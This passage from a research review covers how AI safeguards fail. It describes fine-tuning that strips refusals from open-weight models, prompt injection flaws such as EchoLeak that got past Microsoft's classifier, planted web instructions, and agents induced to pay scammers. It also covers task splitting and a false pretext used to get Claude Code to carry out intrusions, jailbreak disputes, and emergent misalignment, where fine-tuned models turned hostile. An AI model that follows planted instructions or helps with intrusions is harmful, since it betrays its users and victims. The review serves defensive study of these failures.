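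E after safeguard removal is a better indicator of danger than the gap. E after removal doubled between the smallest and largest Llama models, and greater knowledge and greater compliance contributed about equally to the increase.

The measure is still crude. With four choices per question, a model that knew nothing but agreed to everything would score 0.25. Some of the accuracy also comes from clues in the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions gets 46% right, so the smallest Llama model's 57% may reflect very little knowledge. A model may also do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, in which case E is too high.

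Testing an open-weight model only as released can badly mislead developers about its safety. Most of the Llama models looked about equally safe before tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did run such a test on gpt-oss before release, by fine-tuning the model for harmful use.

### Defences meant to survive retraining

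Developers can't control what happens to downloaded weights, so several teams have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One defence simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests afterwards. Another links harmful and harmless abilities, so that training the model to do harm also makes it worse at harmless tasks.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav retested both defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and found that simple, well-known attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. An improvement they propose lowers those rates by only 10–20%.

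According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo earlier defences with a few hundred training steps (updates to the weights) or fewer. Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely stops attacks from another. An attacker who has the weights can therefore choose a stage that the developer did not defend.

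Kuo and colleagues attribute the safeguards' vulnerability to the knowledge that remains in the model. A defence can make refusals harder to remove through fine-tuning, but an attacker who gets past them another way can still access everything the model learned before its safety training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The alternative is to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. A developer can do this by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language and facts.

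O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter first looked for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The stronger version of the filter discarded the rest. The weaker version, used only in the final phase of training, passed those documents to a classifier that could restore harmless ones. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

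The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. On the dangerous biology questions, they scored no better than chance in a version of the test that removes the usual multiple-choice clues. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. The models still substantially resisted learning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

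Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It had no effect on the models whose training data had been filtered, because they had no suppressed knowledge to release.

It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

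Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the knowledge separately. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, the model could answer questions about it. An agent with a search tool could find such texts for itself. Circuit breaking made the model worse at using dangerous material it was given, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied texts. However, an attacker who has to find the right texts gains less from the model and could have read those texts without it.

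Filtering pretraining data seems to work much better against some harms than others. Removing toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small share of documents that a filter can find. If they are right, cyberattacks will be hard to prevent this way, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

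The experiments also used small models that could not hold a conversation, and they tested biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Larger models might infer some of the missing facts from related ones. Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so it cannot help with models that are already public.

Two papers try to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted material. The experiments used general medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times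 as much fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone. If this also works in large models, it would address the worry that a little additional training can undo filtering, but the models would lack knowledge that some legitimate users want.

### Safeguards lost by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found early evidence that customers could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. They fine-tuned models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful examples added. The share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered rose from about 5% to about 30%, and for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 it rose from almost zero to about 16%.

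The Safety Gap Toolkit includes a similar test, with more worrying results. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples chosen because the answers were safe. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 3% to 77% in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 21% to 94% in the largest Qwen model. In the smaller of these Llama models and the largest Qwen model, the safe examples weakened the safeguards slightly more than the 51 harmful examples did.

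Many of those safe examples were refusals of harmful requests, so a few refusals in the training data clearly don't guarantee that a model keeps its safeguards. This weakens the idea that providers can protect a model by mixing refusals into the customer's data, but doesn't refute it. Dombrowski and colleagues did not design their examples to preserve safeguards, and a provider could choose better ones or use more of them.

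The size of the effect varies widely. The smallest Llama model reached only 26%, and in the experiments on shallow safety training, harmless data had almost no effect on Google's Gemma. Training settings probably matter too, and the toolkit adjusts some of them automatically. An honest customer therefore can't infer from other people's results whether their own model is still safe, and has to test it after each round of training. OpenAI advises its customers to do this even when a model has passed the company's own tests.

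Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways other than answering harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person might do. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or expressed hostility to humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

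The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. The model trained without this explanation had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply bad code, and applied it elsewhere. It still refused many openly harmful requests that a model fine-tuned to comply would have answered, so a test that measures only refusals could miss the problem.

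Later work made the effect easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on data containing bad advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that particular patterns in a model's activations predicted the behaviour, and that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Providers could look for those patterns before releasing a tuned model and, if they found them, repair it with a little further training.

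No one knows how often this happens to honest customers. The experiments used consistently bad data, but a company's real files would usually contain a few poor answers among many good ones. The accidental loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues described is more likely, because it doesn't require any bad data.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Fine-tuning that removes safeguards matters more when the models people can download are nearly as capable as closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the lag using an index that combines many tests of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

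Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the delay at about 4.4 months in September by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the delay is shrinking. Both also leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score was similar to that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Anyone who downloads them can run Kimi without the classifiers and access limits that Anthropic places around Fable 5.1, and can try to remove any safety training Kimi has.

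A similar overall score doesn't establish that the two models are equally good at specific tasks such as finding security holes or planning work in a biology laboratory. A model's size also makes fine-tuning somewhat harder. Dombrowski and colleagues could not fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama with their standard tools on eight high-end processors, so they had to compress the model and write a separate procedure. They still fine-tuned it on a single machine, which an attacker could rent.

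A three-month delay gives defenders some time to prepare, for example by using the closed model to find and repair security holes before an equivalent model without safeguards is available. It also limits what a provider's safeguards can achieve, however well they work. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, so a weakness found later stays in all of them.

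## Incidents and measurements from systems in use

Nobody knows how many attacks are made on systems in use or how many succeed, whereas researchers know both numbers for their own experiments. A security company may demonstrate a flaw that no criminal has exploited, and a web page may contain a planted instruction that no agent has followed. People call both of these real-world attacks, so the term doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

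EchoLeak, one of the best-documented prompt injection flaws, has no known victims. Scans of the web have found thousands of planted instructions, but very few are designed to steal anything. In 2025, attackers broke into some organisations by splitting their work into smaller tasks for Anthropic's Claude Code, though nearly all the public information about that campaign comes from Anthropic.

### EchoLeak

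Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could exploit this search by emailing the employee.

The attacker needed no malware and no account at the victim's organisation, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee only had to keep using Copilot normally until it retrieved the email while answering a question. Copilot would then follow the planted instruction, pick out the most sensitive material in its input and send it to the attacker. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) lists internal emails,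 spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk. Copilot's answer would not mention the email, and the employee might at most notice what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft used a classifier to check incoming text for prompt injections, but it missed an email phrased as an ordinary business message. Microsoft also used conventional software to remove outside links from Copilot's answers and stop the browser from contacting unapproved sites, but Aim found a way around both. EchoLeak shows that the conventional limits the NCSC recommends can have gaps too. A programmer can at least close a gap in a rule once someone finds it, whereas a classifier has to handle every new phrasing of an attack.

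Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the repair took five months, which he considered very long. He said this was partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of flaw. Ravia (2025) writes in Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that Aim had also reported more than one version of the attack. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing its findings on 11 June 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

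Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected its customers and that it knew of no exploitation. It rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). These scores measure how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow, not whether any damage occurred. The only known attacks were Aim's own demonstrations on the real product, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind.

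The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be for most flaws, because the attack hid its source from the victim. Probably only Microsoft could look for traces across all its customers. A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found nothing in its own network records. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against a victim.

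A company that hosts its own assistant can fix a flaw without telling anybody. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw that let an attacker obtain information. Microsoft had already fixed it and states that it published the notice only for transparency. The number of published flaws therefore depends partly on how much companies choose to disclose, and a company with a long list may just be more open than its competitors.

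### Planted instructions on the web

To find out how many attacks are in circulation, researchers have searched public web pages for planted instructions, since emails are private.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count of prompt injections on the public web. The researchers used software to search 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers then checked the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for a machine. The rest came from harmless text, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

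The confirmed instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. An agent that read 10,000 random pages would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one page with such instructions. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can try to get a page to the top of the search results for a particular question.

Khodayari and colleagues also searched two databases of internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions. The table sorts these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

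| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

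Only 13 instructions sought confidential information, and nine of those asked only for the developer's instructions to the model. Another 157, counted under disruption, contained more dangerous commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Most of the disruptive instructions told the model to produce nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but some may be meant defensively, since the main targets were crawlers and scrapers that collect pages automatically. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of the instructions themselves.

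The researchers took 100 of the planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for pages reduced to plain text, and 8% for the smallest models in that format. Plain text removes the markup that would show a model that an instruction was hidden from human readers. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the full server response, but those formats also made many inputs too long for some models, which then produced no usable answer.

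These rates don't predict how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Most of the texts were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The models also had no payments to make or private files to leak. A search for known phrases is least likely to find the attacks that matter most, because a capable attacker can disguise the wording, write in another language or show the text only to visitors that look like AI agents.

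Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) studied how the number of planted instructions is changing. Google staff searched several snapshots of the same archive for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the instructions they found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to improve a site's ranking or keep agents away. The malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

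Google didn't publish the counts behind the 32% increase, which could be a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Each snapshot contains between two and three billion pages, so a larger snapshot could explain part of the increase unless Google corrected for it. Google found few attempts at data theft, and at least one was apparently a website author's experiment. It saw little sign that criminals had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to grow in number and quality, because agents can now do more and automation makes attacks cheaper.

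Khodayari and colleagues also checked older copies of the pages where they had found planted instructions in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. The share was 77% six months before the scan and 93% three months before. The figures show that many of these instructions stay online for a long time. They are not a reliable measure of growth, because the sample excludes pages whose owners had removed an instruction before the scan.

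The security company Forcepoint did its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thinks the reuse of templates across websites points to organised tools. The reuse may also be due to copying, since website owners who want to deter scrapers can easily take a suitable line from someone else's site.

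### Attacks aimed at people's money

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, presents this and other cases as proof that criminals now use indirect injection. It describes most earlier cases as minor, such as job applicants hiding praise for themselves in their CVs. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

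The security company Zscaler tested real malicious pages on a range of models in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. It described two campaigns in July 2026. In one, a website posed as documentation for programming software and included instructions for visiting agents to pay $3, or a small amount of cryptocurrency, for a licence. In the other, a fake version of the cryptocurrency site DeBank contained hidden instructions for models to treat the site as the official one.

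Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a closed test environment with no spending limit. Four of them paid for the fake licence: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, GPT-5.4 when the site appeared among other web sources without the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the fake page alone. No model made this mistake when Zscaler included the official site for comparison.

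Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them. The websites were real, but nobody lost money in the test. A spending limit or a permission prompt might have stopped the payments. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the website requested, and Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier schemes. The page showed the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

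These measurements suggest that an agent reading ordinary web pages seldom encounters a serious attack. They are less reassuring about agents that can spend money, because a scam can be profitable even if it works on only a few agents. Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint all sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to look for attacks and to make them sound alarming.

### The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

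In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that the company had discovered in September that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE describes the group as probably linked to China.

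The attackers divided the operation into separate tasks and deceived Claude about its purpose by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. This pretext is particularly hard to handle with safety training and classifiers because real security firms ask for the same work. According to MITRE's entry, Claude found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the network and took data.

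The campaign is good evidence that attackers use task splitting outside the laboratory. It can't show how much the splitting contributed, because the attackers also lied about who they were. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that tests each method alone.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, a figure that the law firm Paul Weiss and others repeated. That share doesn't measure how much the attackers gained from using Claude, which depends on what they could have achieved with other tools, including an open-weight model. A conventional program can also carry out most of the steps in an attack, such as trying thousands of passwords, while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether it succeeds.

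The success rate is just as uncertain. "Some" of about 30 targets is too vague to convert to a percentage. Even an exact number would count organisations rather than attempts, and Claude may have tried hundreds of approaches against each one. Unlike the Arena's organisers, Anthropic has not published the number of failed attempts.

Anthropic's threat intelligence team uncovered the campaign, and Anthropic then banned the accounts. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company also notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added classifiers to detect similar activity. The successful intrusions happened before the bans, so monitoring accounts limited the damage but did not prevent it.

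Anthropic could link this activity to particular accounts and examine it as a whole. The public record provides little evidence about the frequency of campaigns spread across unconnected accounts or several companies' models, because companies can report only what they find.

The published accounts provide little independent confirmation. The Hacker News, Paul Weiss and The National CIO Review all relied on Anthropic's report, and MITRE's entry closely matches it. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes the basic story more credible. But the story also promotes Claude's capabilities and Anthropic's monitoring, so the claims of autonomy deserve more caution than the claim that the campaign took place.

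Anthropic has reported other cases besides this campaign. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labels similar to GTG-1002 under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A growing list of cases could mean that misuse is increasing, Anthropic has become better at finding it, or the company is choosing to publish more.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator and researchers at Amazon separately claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Public discussion often mixed up the two claims, which rest on different evidence. Neither publicly showed that a user had obtained dangerous help beyond what weaker models could give.

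Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards Pliny said on X that he had used several AI agents together to obtain information about cyberattacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He published screenshots and what he said were the model's internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his approach as "multi-agent prompting", which could mean splitting a task among agents or using them to try many different prompts.

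Anthropic replied that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it refused. The company relies mainly on separate classifiers to prevent the most serious misuse, and it told SecurityWeek that he had not defeated them. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information available in public sources. It is plausible that some answers did not come from Fable 5, because it already used Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback. The weaker model could therefore have answered on a sensitive subject while the safeguard was working as intended.

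SecurityWeek reported both sides without confirming either. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) stated flatly that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, but described no evidence. An independent expert could not settle the matter from screenshots alone and would need the full conversations, a record of which model wrote each answer, and a comparison with what other models provide.

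Researchers at Amazon told Anthropic that they had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the ban.

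The government did not publish Amazon's report, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* describes her as the only outside expert known to have seen it. She told The Atlantic, in an interview Willison quotes, that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to repair it. The researchers then carried out some further steps by hand. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and said that Anthropic was not paying her.

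Other reporting supports part of her account. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved, says that other companies' models appear able to produce the same findings. But several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on code showing how to exploit a security hole. Security teams often write such code to understand a flaw, but attackers can also use it.

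Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) described a technique that had found a small number of minor, previously known flaws, but did not mention any code for exploiting them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) acknowledged that the model had written such code in one case. It also reported that every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

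If that comparison is right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost no uplift. It still bypassed a safeguard by getting Fable 5 to do something Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic calls this a borderline case because it deliberately blocks some tasks that are probably harmless, so that a small failure is unlikely to expose a dangerous ability. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which might make it easier to tell minor failures from serious ones.

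Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier blocks more legitimate coding requests too. The 99% figure covers only the known technique.

Counts of working jailbreaks are rare, but 0DIN, an organisation that tests models against catalogues of known attacks, found 11 for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The trend probably reflects better safeguards, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 cut the testing short, so the true drop may be smaller. A count also gives a trivial bypass the same weight as a universal one. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. 0DIN blamed the government's order on Pliny's announcement, whereas Anthropic, Fortune and Axios trace it to Amazon's report.

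### Modified open-weight models in circulation

Anthropic could investigate these cases because it had records of how people used Claude. A developer has no such records for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

People also share models with the refusals already removed, so a user does not need to know how to fine-tune one. Safety researchers commonly use such models, including in some of the experiments on decomposition, but research use is not evidence of how often criminals use them.

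Download counts would be a poor substitute for records of misuse. They would include downloads by security researchers and by novelists trying to avoid refusals, as well as by people with harmful plans, and would leave out copies that users pass to one another. An investigator would usually have to get access to the attacker's computer or find the model inside malicious software to learn which model the attacker had used.

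Comparing the number of published incidents for closed-weight and open-weight models would be misleading. Companies can find and report misuse of services they monitor, but no provider monitors a modified model that someone runs on their own computer. Attackers might be using open-weight models more often even if almost every published case involved a closed-weight model.

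## Developers' release tests for prompt injection

Developers attack their own models before release and publish the results in system cards. The newest cards cover Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google last updated the Argon card on 13 October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The September 2026 cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 report results on nearly the same collection of attacks, which allows a fairly direct comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic.

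An attacker using those attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. But in a separate test of coding agents, a stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts against Fable 5.1. The results differ partly because the second attacker was stronger and partly because an older model answered many of the requests in Fable 5.1's place.

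### GPT-Red

Human red teams work slowly and can't produce enough successful attacks to train a model on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced an automated attacker that, much like a human tester, sends an attack and revises it based on the model's response.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defending models and both sides learn at the same time by trial and reward. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack while still completing its original task. A defender therefore can't succeed by ignoring everything it reads. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

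For each scenario, OpenAI specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file, and what the agent must do for the attack to succeed. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use its skills.

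To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI made an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts made by GPT-Red or by the human attackers, and a difference there could account for much of that gap. The human figure also looks low compared with the public competition, where participants broke the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The result is good evidence that GPT-Red can attack unfamiliar scenarios, but weaker evidence of how far it surpasses skilled people with plenty of time.

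OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a system in real use, a vending machine in its office. The machine, made by Andon Labs, has an AI agent that manages prices and orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, where it could see the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

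Few outside attackers would have such a good simulation to practise on. Still, the attacks worked on the real agent as well as in the simulation, which a purely simulated test can't show.

To see how much the special training had contributed, OpenAI also set GPT-Red against its coding agent Codex, running on the small GPT-5.4 mini, in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. For comparison, it simply instructed GPT-5.5 to act as the attacker. GPT-Red stole data in more of the scenarios and used fewer tokens.

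### Training models on the attacks

GPT-Red's main purpose is to supply attacks for training. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against successively stronger versions of GPT-Red, and used the finished version to train GPT-5.6. An early version discovered a type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of that generation. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

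Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

OpenAI also measured the 0.05% against GPT-Red, an attacker that Sol had trained against. The test used environments held back from training, so Sol couldn't have memorised the scenarios, but it could still have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker with a different style might succeed more often.

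OpenAI tested Sol's general abilities and gave it tasks designed to expose unnecessary refusals, to check that it had not become harder to hijack only because it did less. The company reports that the training did not reduce Sol's normal capabilities.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks in the company's automated test, and Astra resisted 99.79%. Astra's failure rate, 0.21%, was about an eighteenth of Sol's 3.77%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

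A score of 99.99% on the direct test leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. OpenAI has already retired two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. The security company NeuralTrust reported that Sol had scored 1.000 on connectors in June but 0.910 on function calling. Sol was therefore still failing parts of the function-calling test less than three months before OpenAI dropped it from its September card. Retiring easy tests makes sense, but it makes it harder for outsiders to track progress over several generations of models.

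Another experiment in the Astra card closely resembles indirect injection, although OpenAI reports it under alignment. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task without internet access, but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

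OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the same model had resisted more than 96% of the indirect attacks in the automated test. Sol's resistance evidently did not carry over well to planted text in an unusual setting. Astra's perfect score on the message board does not show how Astra would do in untested settings.

OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach it used to generate the attacks in its main injection tests, so an outside benchmark is a useful check on the improvement.

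### The benchmark built from Arena attacks

Gray Swan collected the attacks participants submitted to its competitions in early 2026, removed duplicates and kept those that worked on many models. Anthropic reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI for 1,810. The attacks are meant to cause serious and often irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data and payments the user didn't intend. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

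| Model | Attack success rate after 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Misuse classifiers with fallback, no injection probes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Misuse classifiers with fallback, no injection probes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Misuse classifiers with fallback, no injection probes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | A version with safeguards enabled |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever Google's public service included |
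| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not specified |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company in Anthropic's comparison. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

Astra clearly improved on Sol here too, but by less than in OpenAI's own test, which was built on GPT-Red. If attempts were independent, the success rates after 15 attempts, 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt. Astra's single-attempt rate would then be a bit more than a quarter of Sol's, compared with an eighteenth in OpenAI's test. One would expect this difference if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, but it isn't proof, because the two tests use different scenarios.

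Anthropic publishes the rates for one, ten and 15 attempts, which makes it possible to check the independence formula. Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. The formula predicts

1 − (1 − 0.004)^15 = 5.8%

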